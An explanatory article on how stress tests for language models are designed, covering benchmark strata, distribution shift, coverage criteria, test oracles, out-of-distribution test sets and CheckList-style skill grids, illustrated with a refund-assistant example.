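# Stress-testing language models under distribution shift and adversarial inputs: how tests are designed to cover a task

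## What is a stress test, and what does it mean to cover a task?

A language model is a program that has learned to answer written inputs from large amounts of text. People who build or buy these models usually compare them on a standard benchmark, a fixed, published set of test items with a scoring rule. A stress test runs a model on inputs chosen to differ from the benchmark's items or to be harder. These inputs might contain typing errors, or come from a group of users whom the benchmark leaves out. Nobody can try every input, so the tester has to decide what to include. Coverage is the share of a stated list of things to test that a set of tests (a test suite) reaches at least once.

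The term "stress test" comes from engineering, where testers push a system past its normal operating load to find weaknesses and confirm that it meets its specification. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The model that scored best on the standard benchmark got 74% of that benchmark right. It got only 15% right on pairs in which one word is replaced by its opposite ("I love the Cinderella story", "I hate the Cinderella story"), where blind guessing would get 33%. A score that far below guessing suggests that the model had learned a rule that fails on such pairs, probably that two sentences that share most of their words must agree. Models of that generation are long obsolete, but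 the method is still used.

### What a benchmark score estimates

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers' questions about refunds. The shop's testers pick four yes/no conditions that might matter: whether a message is misspelled, whether it is long, whether its writer is a non-native English speaker, and whether it asks two questions. They draw 1,000 of last month's messages at random and check the assistant's answers. It gets 92.2% of them right.

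That figure estimates average correctness over one population of inputs, namely last month's messages to this shop. Say that 950 of the sampled messages ask a single question, and the assistant gets 912 of them right (96%). The other 50 put two questions in one, and it gets 10 of those right (20%). The two-question messages form a stratum, meaning one part of a task's inputs that testers run and report separately. An overall score weights the accuracy in each stratum by that stratum's share of the inputs:

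0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.922

Because two-question messages had a weight of 0.05, failing all of them could lower the assistant's score by at most five points. Suppose the shop then adds a help page that answers the simple questions, and half of the remaining messages ask two questions. The same assistant now scores 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 58%. If its developers tuned it on the earlier messages, this is a distribution shift, which is a difference between the population of inputs that developers trained or tuned a model on and the population they test it on.

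Readers of a benchmark score usually want to know how a model performs beyond the particular questions in the benchmark. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample from that universe. A difference between two models can therefore be significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

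Generalizing from a sample of test items to the universe also depends on how the test's designers chose the sample. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for even part of their items, while 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. Their example is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance on problems with larger numbers.

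A single average often hides uneven performance. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, in which scores by topic ranged from 27% to 74% while the overall score was 54%. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) measured how evenly 36 models performed across the subdomains of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, then thinned out the over-represented subdomains, which amounts to changing the weights in the sum above. Accuracy often changed significantly on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, but stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of general yes/no questions. A stable average is some evidence that the score doesn't depend mainly on one heavily weighted part of the benchmark.

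All of this assumes that the testers know what the strata are. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that the data's labels did not mark. The shop's testers could likewise miss a difference in performance if they had never thought to count the questions in a message.

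### Why an input may be hard

Splitting a benchmark into strata helps only with inputs that the benchmark already contains, which is not enough. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models repeatedly with identical data and settings, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that fixes a model's starting point. The models did equally well on ordinary held-out data but performed differently on stress tests, so testers could not have used the ordinary scores to decide which models to trust.

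D'Amour and colleagues used three kinds of stress test. A stratified evaluation splits an existing test set by some feature and compares the parts. A shifted evaluation draws test inputs from a new distribution. A contrastive evaluation modifies a single input and checks whether the output changes when it should not. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate-cancer prediction, still lists the same three as the common kinds.

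For reading a result, though, it matters more why the inputs are hard, and there are three reasons that testers need to keep apart.

An input may come from a different population without anyone having tampered with it. For example, if the shop starts selling abroad, it will get more messages from non-native writers. Accuracy on a random sample of these messages estimates accuracy on all of them, so the shop can use it to predict how many customers will get wrong answers.

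A tester may also alter a familiar input without changing its meaning, for instance by misspelling "refund". This is called a meaning-preserving perturbation. Because the original and altered messages have the same correct answer, any consistent drop in accuracy must come from the alteration. We can learn little from the drop about how often customers misspell things. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) groups ordinary typing errors with shifts between regions or platforms as "natural perturbations", and separates both from inputs that someone has crafted to exploit a model's weaknesses.

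Finally, a test may include adversarial inputs, which somebody has chosen or altered because they make a model answer wrongly, while the correct answer stays clear to people. For example, a tester might try forty spellings of "refund" and keep the one that makes the assistant fail. The same typing error can be an ordinary perturbation or an adversarial input, depending on how the tester chose it.

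Selection of this kind changes what a failure rate means. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very difficult questions, contributors could submit an exact-match question only if every model in an automatic check had got it wrong, so those models' low scores were partly a result of the entry rule. Testers can also select unintentionally, by searching the results for weak spots and reporting them from the same data. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, guard against this by searching on one set of tasks and checking on another. In their study of 480 runs on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, one way of organising the assistant's work looked 3.75 points better on the search tasks but no better on the second set.

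### Coverage, and a program that passes its tests

A tester with any of these designs still has to decide when the suite is broad enough. Programmers have long faced the same question, and one of their answers is to count which parts of a program the tests run. Suppose the shop's policy allows returns of opened items up to and including day 14, and of unopened items up to and including day 30. A programmer writes:

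```
def refund_allowed(days, opened):
    if opened:
        return days <= 14
    else:
        return days < 30
```

One test uses an opened item on day 10, and another uses an unopened item on day 10. The program correctly allows both refunds. The two tests run every line and take both branches of the "if", so coverage is 100% by the usual measures. But the last line is wrong. It should read "<= 30", and as written the program refuses a refund to a customer who returns an unopened item on day 30.

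The general formula is simple:

coverage = items reached ÷ items listed

The result depends on who wrote the list. A second tester, who knows that programmers often make mistakes in code that handles deadlines, might list the day before, the day of and the day after each one: 13, 14 and 15 for opened items, and 29, 30 and 31 for unopened ones. The same two tests reach none of the six items on this list, so coverage is 0%. Software testers use the term "coverage criterion" for the rule that produces such a list and determines when a test has reached an item. ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* ties the items to a "test objective", so every list needs a purpose. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a language model wrote a booking program from a customer's description. A test suite can run all of the program's code and still check only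 that bookings can be made and cancelled, even if the customer asked for more.

Code coverage is a limited guide to how many faults a test suite will catch. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, built 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs, planted small faults in the code, and counted how many each suite caught. Larger suites reach more code and catch more faults, but among suites of equal size the correlation between coverage and faults caught was only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage did no better. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) repeats the experiment with real bugs and suites written by language models. Correlations were below 0.5 across all the suites and typically below 0.2 among suites from the same model. The relationship was stronger when each model's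 suites were averaged and the models compared, so coverage may still help in choosing which model to use for writing tests.

Low coverage figures are easier to interpret than high ones. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) point out on Google's testing blog that low coverage guarantees that large areas of a product go untested, while high coverage guarantees only that the tests executed the code. They advise engineers to look first at what the tests miss.

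The analogy with language models weakens at two points. Anyone can list a program's lines, but no document lists everything a refund question might involve. A single test of a language model also reveals much less about the item being tested. Running the faulty line above with day 30 gives the same wrong answer every time, whereas the condition "two questions in one" includes an endless variety of messages, some of which the assistant handles well. Testing one such message is enough to count the condition as covered. Even with the fifty messages in the shop's sample, ten of which the assistant got right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 11% to 33%.

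Researchers have nonetheless applied coverage to language models, using four kinds of list. The first lists the skills a task requires, such as working out a deadline from a purchase date. The second lists combinations of difficulties that should occur together in a message. The third lists internal states of the model, such as which of its artificial neurons become active. The fourth lists topics or concepts. *Uncovering Competency Gaps* uses this kind to look for concepts on which a model does badly and concepts that a benchmark barely contains. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers on coverage for neural networks and found a common assumption that exploring more of a model's behaviour makes finding its errors more likely. The survey treats the link between internal coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

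Practical limits also shape these lists. Naik and colleagues sorted a sample of their best model's errors into nine categories and built tests for six of them. They left out real-world knowledge, which accounted for 12% of the errors, because such items were hard to produce in bulk without human help. A suite that covers all six tested categories therefore covers two-thirds of the categories they began with.

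### Who decides which answers are right

Testing an item is useful only if someone can tell whether the answer was correct. Testers call whatever decides this the oracle, which may be an answer key, a rule, or a person or model acting as judge. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, describe a test as an input, a program, an output and an oracle, and consider the oracle the difficult part. It is easy for a function that identifies leap years, because the calendar rule determines whether 1900 was a leap year. For most programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and finding them by hand takes a lot of work.

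Text is even more expensive to grade, because a correct answer can take many forms. "Yes, until Friday" and "You still have three days" may both be right, but a program that compares the output with a stored phrase would reject at least one. Most benchmarks therefore ask for answers that a program can match. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching and 13.0% used human ratings. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work tasks, experts needed over an hour on average to grade each comparison, and they agreed with one another 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, at much lower cost.

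Answer keys can be wrong as well. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a recheck of Humanity's Last Exam in which reviewers revised 1,143 items. On items where the question or the reference answer had been wrong, the average accuracy of eight models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points after correction. Such errors are especially harmful in a stress test, because a tester who collects inputs that models appear to fail will also collect inputs for which the answer key is wrong.

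Meaning-preserving changes reduce grading work because the altered input keeps the original's answer. The tester still has to confirm that the change worked. When Naik and colleagues swapped words for their opposites, at least two of three human readers agreed that the sentences now contradicted each other in 86% of a sample, so perhaps one item in seven had a doubtful label. Letting a model write test items freely is riskier. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, had models write deliberately wrong answers for a test of judging models, and a misplaced length limit cut many of the Turkish answers to a few words. One judge then appeared to be 32 points less accurate in Turkish than in English. The false result persisted when the test grew from 50 items to 500, and Ballı discovered the problem only by reading the raw text. In a comparison set made by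 a simple rule that replaced a number in each sentence, an automatic check caught every item in which the replacement had silently failed.

The refund assistant has a better oracle than most, because the shop has a written policy. If testers misspell a message or add irrelevant detail, the original answer is still correct. If a message combines two questions, testers need a new two-part answer key, and for messages from non-native writers, somebody has to work out what the customer meant before looking up the rule. Four yes/no conditions make sixteen combinations. Testing each with fifty messages would produce 800 answers, and checking them at three minutes each would take forty hours for one version of one assistant.

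## How are test sets built to differ from the data a model was trained on?

Suppose the refund shop tuned its assistant on messages from customers in its home country and now wants to know how well the assistant will work for customers abroad. The testers need an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set, one drawn from a population other than a stated reference population, which here is the home customers' messages.

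Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish two kinds of shift, using X for the inputs and Y for the correct answers. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, but each input keeps its correct answer, so P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, foreign customers may write longer messages while the policy still gives them thirty days. Under semantic shift, P(Y|X) itself changes, as it would if foreign law gave customers sixty days, and the test needs a new answer key. The test sets in this section mostly cover covariate shift, which a model that has really learned the task has a fair chance of handling.

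### Pairing datasets for the same task

Researchers used to build OOD tests from datasets that were already public. The recipe had four steps:

1. Choose a reference dataset, usually a large one, and train the model on it.
2. Find other datasets for the same task whose text comes from somewhere else.
3. Convert their answer labels to match those of the reference dataset.
4. Test the trained model on all of them and compare the scores.

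Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, kept the training sets from GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and added 15 outside test sets across eight tasks. For example, a model trained to label film reviews as positive or negative is tested on reviews from Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart. They had to adapt some of the outside data. For one task they rewrote questions about news articles into GLUE's format, and for another they rounded similarity scores to whole numbers.

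Scores fell by an average of 20% relative to the original score. The best model dropped from 89.2 to 74.6, or 16%. Yang and colleagues also paid people to label 1,000 items from each outside set after seeing a few examples from the reference set. People averaged about 87% on the reference tasks and 80% on the outside ones, so some of the models' decline probably came from harder or messier items and would have appeared even if the text had been familiar.

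Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, 2023) thought many earlier pairings of training and test data were too easy to reveal much. Their benchmark, BOSS, has five tasks: judging sentiment, detecting toxic comments, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding names in text, and answering questions about a passage. Each task has one reference dataset and three shifted ones. To choose the shifted datasets, the team looked for text from different sources, measured its similarity to the reference text, and favoured datasets on which a model trained on the reference lost the most accuracy.

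That last criterion makes BOSS demanding, but it also exaggerates the failures, as the entry rule did for Humanity's Last Exam. One of the toxic-comment sets also consists of adversarial inputs. The average drop on BOSS is therefore a poor estimate of how much a model's performance falls when only the source of the text changes.

The sentiment task shows a further problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for T5, a small model that Yuan and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews, and GPT-3.5, a much larger OpenAI model that they gave only an instruction.

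| Test set | T5, trained on Amazon reviews | GPT-3.5, instruction only |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (reference) | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| DynaSent | 47.4 | 74.5 |
| SemEval | 49.9 | 68.3 |
| SST | 75.2 | 77.0 |

T5 was trained on Amazon reviews (the first row), so the other three test sets differ from its training data. GPT-3.5 also does worse on those three, but it was not trained on Amazon reviews in this experiment, so it is not clear what data the three sets are supposed to differ from.

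### When the training data is most of the web

OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on an enormous, unpublished body of text that may include film reviews, tweets and perhaps the test sets themselves. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, can make the model look better on new material than it is. The drop from 86% to 68% could mean that SemEval's texts were unfamiliar, or only that they are hard to label. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say which of their datasets are OOD for such models. They accept a shift as confirmed only when the test data appeared after the developers stopped collecting training text. GLUE-X raises the same concern about ChatGPT.

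Researchers have nevertheless continued to label datasets OOD. Flipkart reviews were a reasonable OOD test for GLUE-X, because its models had learned the task from film reviews. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) then used Flipkart reviews and a set of medical diagnoses to test Llama 2 and Mixtral, two families of general-purpose models, and stated that they assumed both datasets were OOD. The assumption may be right, but the comparison no longer included the film reviews or any other training data in their place. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in their survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, still define OOD performance by reference to the training distribution. The definition is sensible, but outsiders cannot apply it to a model whose training data is secret.

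Researchers who train a model from scratch can fully control its training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote. The stories should contain practically no typing errors, so misspelled words are new to a model trained only on them. The researchers can set the degree of shift by choosing what percentage of words to misspell. However, the experiment only tests a toy model.

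A second option is to search published training data for the test material. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, estimates with 95% confidence that the overlap between one of its image sets and the training data is at most 5% for at least 90% of open models. For closed models, the researchers had to rely on indirect evidence.

Testers can also write or collect new items after a model's training cut-off. This rules out copying from the training data, provided the new items don't repeat old text. But the items may still be of the same kind as the training data, since a refund question from this week may be nearly identical to one from five years ago.

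Finally, a tester can define the shift relative to a reference that everyone can inspect, instead of the training data. CORE-Bench is a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce the results of published research by running its code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) introduces CORE-Bench OOD, which keeps the same kind of task but changes the mix of disciplines to ten engineering tasks, five in physics, two in economics and two in computer science. "Out of distribution" here means that the mix differs from CORE-Bench's, which a reader can check. The top five agents all scored near the ceiling, with no statistically significant difference between them.

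This is good evidence that strong agents can transfer the skill to new disciplines, though the set is small. The builders began with 30 tasks, removed 12, edited 8 and added 6, then removed 5 more tasks in which they found errors using agents' logs. That left 19 tasks, so an agent that solved 18 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 99% for its success rate.

### Splitting real messages by time, user group and place

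A company that tunes a model for its own customers knows its reference population exactly, because that population is the tuning data. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) built a large study called LENS around this case in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They used WildChat, about a million conversations that people had with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. Users got free access in exchange for letting researchers use the data. Seegmiller and Preum kept the opening messages that a classifier had marked as English, along with the replies, which left 479,000 pairs. WildChat records when each message was sent and roughly where from, so they could divide the pairs in three ways.

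One study split messages by time, user group and place. It sorted the messages by date, cut them into twelve equal blocks, and tested a model tuned on the earlier blocks with messages from a later one. To form user groups, it treated each internet address as one user and sorted users by how early they first appeared and how many messages they sent per day, which gave eight groups with enough data. The places were nine regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Pairing a reference set with a shifted test set in every available way produced 192 settings.

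In each setting, Seegmiller and Preum compared two copies of the same base model. They tuned one copy on the reference messages, so it was mismatched to the test, and the other on different messages from the same source as the test, so it was matched. Both copies answered the same 100 test messages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie. With 27 reference datasets and three base models, the researchers tuned 81 mismatched models in all.

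They also measured how different the two sets of messages were, mainly with a score called MAUVE, which other researchers had designed for comparing machine-written with human text. It takes four steps to calculate:

1. A language model converts 1,000 messages from each side into lists of numbers (embeddings), so that similar messages get similar numbers.
2. A program groups neighbouring embeddings into clusters and counts what share of each side's messages falls in each cluster. Call the two sets of shares P and Q.
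3. The program blends them, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for many values of λ between 0 and 1, and measures how far P and Q each lie from the blend. It uses a blend because the standard measure of distance becomes infinite when one side has no messages in a cluster that the other side uses.
4. The distances trace a curve as λ varies, and MAUVE is the area under it.

The score is close to 1 when the two sets are spread across the clusters in the same proportions and close to 0 when they share few clusters, so a lower score means more shift. Random samples from the whole of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other, so chance alone lowers the score by about 0.04.

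| Messages differ by | Settings | MAUVE | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as a "73% average loss". This is the average of the three loss rates, meaning that the mismatched model lost an average of 73% of its head-to-head comparisons with the matched one. It is not a fall in accuracy, and it does not measure how much worse the losing answers were. If the matched model's answers were always slightly better, the loss rate would be 100%, even if customers hardly noticed the difference.

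The effect of time is fairly mild. Excluding ties, the mismatched model lost about 54% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if both models were equally good. Both the loss rate and the measured shift tended to grow as the gap between tuning and testing lengthened.

The user-group result is harder to explain because the loss rate was twice as high as for the time periods, even though the user groups differed less as measured by MAUVE. This may be partly because the two models compared on the time axis shared many months of data, while those on the other two axes drew on separate groups or regions. The time axis had this overlap because the matched model's data ran from the start of the collection up to the test period. Repetition may also have helped the matched models. Seegmiller and Preum read a sample of messages and found that heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly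 with small changes. They kept the matched model's tuning messages separate from the test messages, but a model tuned on a user's templates could still have an advantage on that user's other messages. The loss rate between models tuned on two random samples of WildChat would help interpret this result, but the study gives a random baseline only for the measures of shift.

Language probably accounts for some of the difference between regions, since one of the supposedly English messages from Paris is in French. The size of a difference depends on the measure. Seegmiller and Preum also compared perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns text a lower probability, and found that the user groups differed slightly less than random samples did.

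### From small tuned models to frontier models

The base models in LENS had 7 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, which is small by current standards. Seegmiller and Preum trained each model with a single pass through 5,000 or 10,000 examples. Doubling the model's size did not help. On user groups, the loss rate was 88% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 89% for the 14-billion one. The study is directly relevant to a shop that tunes a small open model on its own messages, and it suggests collecting examples from new groups of customers before serving them.

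A shop that rents a frontier model learns much less from LENS, which compares two choices of tuning data on the same base model. That comparison can't show how often either model gave a bad answer, let alone how often a far stronger model would. The BOSS table also suggests that small tuned models are a poor guide to larger ones, since the small model's large losses on DynaSent and SemEval came after narrow training that GPT-3.5 never had. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that models answer more consistently under varied test set-ups on benchmarks where they already score highly. It varied the set-up rather than the population, but its result is another reason not to assume that small models' weaknesses carry over, as are the near-ceiling scores across disciplines on CORE-Bench OOD. The best way to find out how a frontier model handles a shifted population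 is to test that model on it.

### Differences that nobody recorded

Grading answers from a new population takes time, so testers may want to predict accuracy there from answers they have already graded. A common method is reweighting, which keeps the accuracy for each type of message but changes how much each type counts, as in the help-page example. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that this corrects only for differences that the tester's model of the text captures. The relevant difference may lie outside the text, such as who wrote it, or may be lost when a program converts the text into numbers, as MAUVE's first step does.

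Suppose the shop is American and a customer writes that she bought a lamp on "03/04". At home this usually means March 4, whereas in most other countries it means 3 April. The testers can see whether a message contains a date in figures, but often not which order the writer had in mind. The true position, unknown to them, is as follows:

| Type of message | Share at home | Share abroad | Assistant correct |
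|---|---|---|---|
| No date in figures | 80% | 50% | 96% |
| Date with month first | 18% | 10% | 95% |
| Date with day first | 2% | 40% | 45% |

At home the assistant gets 94.8% of messages right. The testers know that it gets 96% of undated messages and 90% of dated ones right, and they can see that half of the foreign messages contain a date. Reweighting therefore gives

0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 93.0%

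The true figure abroad is

0.5 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 75.5%

Reweighting captures less than two points of a nineteen-point fall. A larger sample of home messages would not help, because the estimate treats all dated messages alike.

Lin and colleagues respond by calculating how wrong the reweighted estimate could be. Their limit on the error is a product of five numbers:

error ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

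The testers can calculate the last two. σ, here 0.22, measures how much the assistant's mistakes vary in ways the visible features don't predict, and ν, here 1.25, measures how uneven the weights are. The other three depend on the missing variable. C_Y reflects how much knowing it would improve predictions of mistakes, C_D how much knowing it would change the weights, and ρ how closely those two effects are correlated. If customers abroad wrote dates in the same order as customers at home, knowing the order would not change the weights, so C_D and the error would both be zero.

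With the true values from the table (ρ = 1, C_Y = 0.30 and C_D = 2.09), the limit is 17.5 points, which is exactly the gap between 93.0% and 75.5%. The testers don't have these values, so they must assume some. Lin and colleagues suggest hiding a variable that the testers do have and calculating how much it would have mattered. If the shop's testers hide whether a message contains a date, the product of the three unknowns is 0.08 instead of the true 0.63, and the worst case is about 91%. This method works only if the missing variable is no stronger than the one the testers hid, and in this example it is much stronger.

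Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used GPT-4.1's results on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to predict its results on altered versions of the same problems. They expected that GPT-4.1 had seen the originals in training but not the altered versions. The standard adjusted estimate was too optimistic for both superficial alterations and those that changed a problem's logic, and the error was larger for the latter. The worst-case limit reached the true score when they assumed a strong enough missing variable, but they used the true scores to choose that strength. The result therefore shows that the method can describe the error, but not that a tester could have predicted it.

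When Lin and colleagues used the limit to train models, a moderately pessimistic assumption improved accuracy on the new population, but an extremely pessimistic one reduced it. The best value for the product of the three unknowns was about 0.8 on one dataset and 0.06 on another, so there is no obvious default.

Testers who can get a few answers from the new population graded should probably start there. If the shop graded the answers to fifty randomly chosen foreign messages and found 38 correct, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 63% to 86%, which is enough to reject the estimate of 93%. At the three minutes per answer assumed earlier, the grading would take two and a half hours. The worst-case limit is most useful when nobody can grade even that many answers, for example because the new customers have not arrived yet.

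### What a builder has to state

A test set is "out of distribution" only relative to some other body of data, so its builder should name that data. It might be the data used to tune a model, last quarter's customer messages, or an existing benchmark. If the model's full training data is secret, the builder can still design a test set that differs from one of these, but cannot conclude that the test material was new to the model.

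The builder of a test set should state how it differs from the training data, for example in time, user group, place or subject, and what stayed the same. If a test changes both the customers' country and the product range, its results can't show which change caused a drop in performance. Builders who chose items because models failed on them should say so, since that is a different kind of test.

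The third thing to report is the size of the shift, with the measure used and a baseline from two random samples of the reference population. A statement for the shop might read: "Reference: 10,000 opening messages from home customers, January to March, used for tuning. Axis: customer's country, same months and products. Size: MAUVE 0.40, against 0.96 for random samples of home messages." Some researchers have argued that many OOD tests reveal little about robustness. With a statement like this, readers could at least judge whether the test inputs differed much from the reference. They could not use it to predict accuracy because, as LENS found with user groups, a smaller measured shift can come with a much higher loss rate.

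## How are tests derived from a list of the skills a task needs?

A test set drawn from a new population can show that accuracy has fallen, but it seldom shows which skill the model lacks. The refund assistant might do badly on foreign customers' messages because it misreads dates or because it loses track of long sentences. Testers can also list the skills the task needs and build tests for each one.

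### A grid of skills and test types

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a procedure called CheckList. The tester draws a grid with one row per language skill and one column per type of test, then tries to fill every cell where a test makes sense. The paper suggests starting with ten skills, including vocabulary, negation, the order of events, and working out who a pronoun refers to.

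The columns come from software testing. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple inputs with known answers. An invariance test applies a meaning-preserving perturbation and checks that the model's answer stays the same. A directional expectation test alters an input in a way that should push the answer in a known direction. Here are three cells for the refund assistant:

| Skill | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
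|---|---|---|---|
| Working out a deadline | "I bought a kettle 30 days ago and it's still sealed. Can I return it?" must get a yes | | |
| Reading misspelled words | | Changing "refund" to "refnud" must leave the answer unchanged | |
| Noticing whether an item is open | | | Changing "unopened" to "opened" must never turn a no into a yes |

The last test works because the shop gives opened items 14 days and unopened items 30, so opening a parcel can never make a customer eligible for a refund. Neither this test nor the misspelling test needs known answers, so the shop could run both on thousands of old messages that nobody has graded. But an assistant that refuses every refund would pass both, so the grid also needs tests with known answers.

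Templates make those tests easy to produce. A tester writes "I bought {item} {days} days ago and {condition}", lists the values for each slot, and has a program generate every combination. With twenty items, five ways of phrasing the question and the six cases around the shop's two deadlines, this produces 600 messages, all with answers taken from the policy. But the messages contain only five sentence patterns, so they are much weaker evidence than 600 messages from different customers. Researchers have since used templates to regenerate mathematics problems with new numbers.

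Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on commercial services that label text as positive, negative or neutral, and on research models including BERT, which they had tuned on film reviews. These are some of the failure rates, in percent, for systems as they stood in November 2019:

| What the test checks | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" is not negative | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 |
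| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" is not negative | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 |
| A present opinion outweighs a past one | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 |
| Swapping one place name for another changes nothing | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 |

The published selection favours tests with high failure rates, so it doesn't measure how often these services went wrong overall. But it shows why splitting an existing benchmark into strata is not enough. BERT was right on 91.5% of the benchmark's own sentences that contain a negation, but it failed 74% of CheckList's sentences in which neutral text separates the negation from the praise, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great".

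### Small edits that change the correct answer

Templates produce rather artificial sentences. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, start from real benchmark items instead. They worry that a benchmark reflects the habits of the people who write it. In one large collection of sentence pairs, the word "cat" almost never appears when the second sentence follows from the first, so a model can rule out that answer from the word alone. Collecting more items in the same way would reproduce the pattern.

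Their remedy is to have experts, ideally the people who built the dataset, edit each item slightly so that the correct answer usually changes. The item and its edited versions form a contrast set. For the shop, one set might be:

- "I bought a lamp 20 days ago and it's still sealed." (refund)
- "I bought a lamp 20 days ago and I've opened it." (no refund)
- "I bought a lamp 40 days ago and it's still sealed." (no refund)

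A model gets credit for a group only if it answers every message in the group correctly. Suppose an assistant ignores whether the lamp is open. It gives the same answer to the first two messages, so it always gets exactly one of them right. On such pairs, it scores 50% if each message is scored separately and 0% if each pair is scored as a group.

When a group counts as right only if every item in it is right, a high score per item can become a much lower score per group. If an assistant gets 90% of items right and its mistakes are independent, it gets a whole group of *k* items right with probability 0.9^*k*. That is 73% for groups of three, 59% for groups of five and 35% for groups of ten. In practice mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose the assistant gets 50 of the 500 items in a hundred groups of five wrong. Its group score is 50% if those mistakes fall in 50 different groups, and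 90% if they fill ten groups completely. Group scores therefore depend on group size and on how the mistakes cluster, so readers should not compare them across datasets.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model on each that was at or near the best available at the time. On DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage, the score fell from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the edited items, and the model answered every item correctly in only 39.0% of groups. The table gives three other cases. Its last column gives a rough estimate of the group score if mistakes had been independent and all groups were of average size.

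| Task | Original items | Edited items | Whole groups | If mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 79 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | 17 |
| Sentence structure (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 30 |

On BoolQ the mistakes cluster heavily, so the model seems to have handled some passages however the experts edited the question and failed on others. The sentence-structure model, which had to decide which word a phrase belongs to, did worse than it would have if its mistakes were independent. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders" the last four words describe the talks, while in "They demanded talks with great urgency" the last three describe the demanding. The model tended to analyze both sentences the same way and so got one right and one wrong, a pattern that an average over single items would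 hardly reveal.

The edited items might have been harder than the originals. To check, the researchers who had not written the items answered a sample from four of the datasets. Their scores barely changed between original and edited film reviews (94.3 to 93.9) but fell from 95.2 to 88.4 on Quoref, a set of questions about who or what a passage refers to. Greater difficulty may therefore explain some of the model's 15-point drop on Quoref.

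An edit usually took an expert one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand edits. The experts did not look at a model's answers while editing, because they wanted to test the task rather than one model's quirks. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can show that a model has not learned a distinction, but not that it has, because passing a group shows only that the model handled the few edits in it.

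### A model proposes, a person steers

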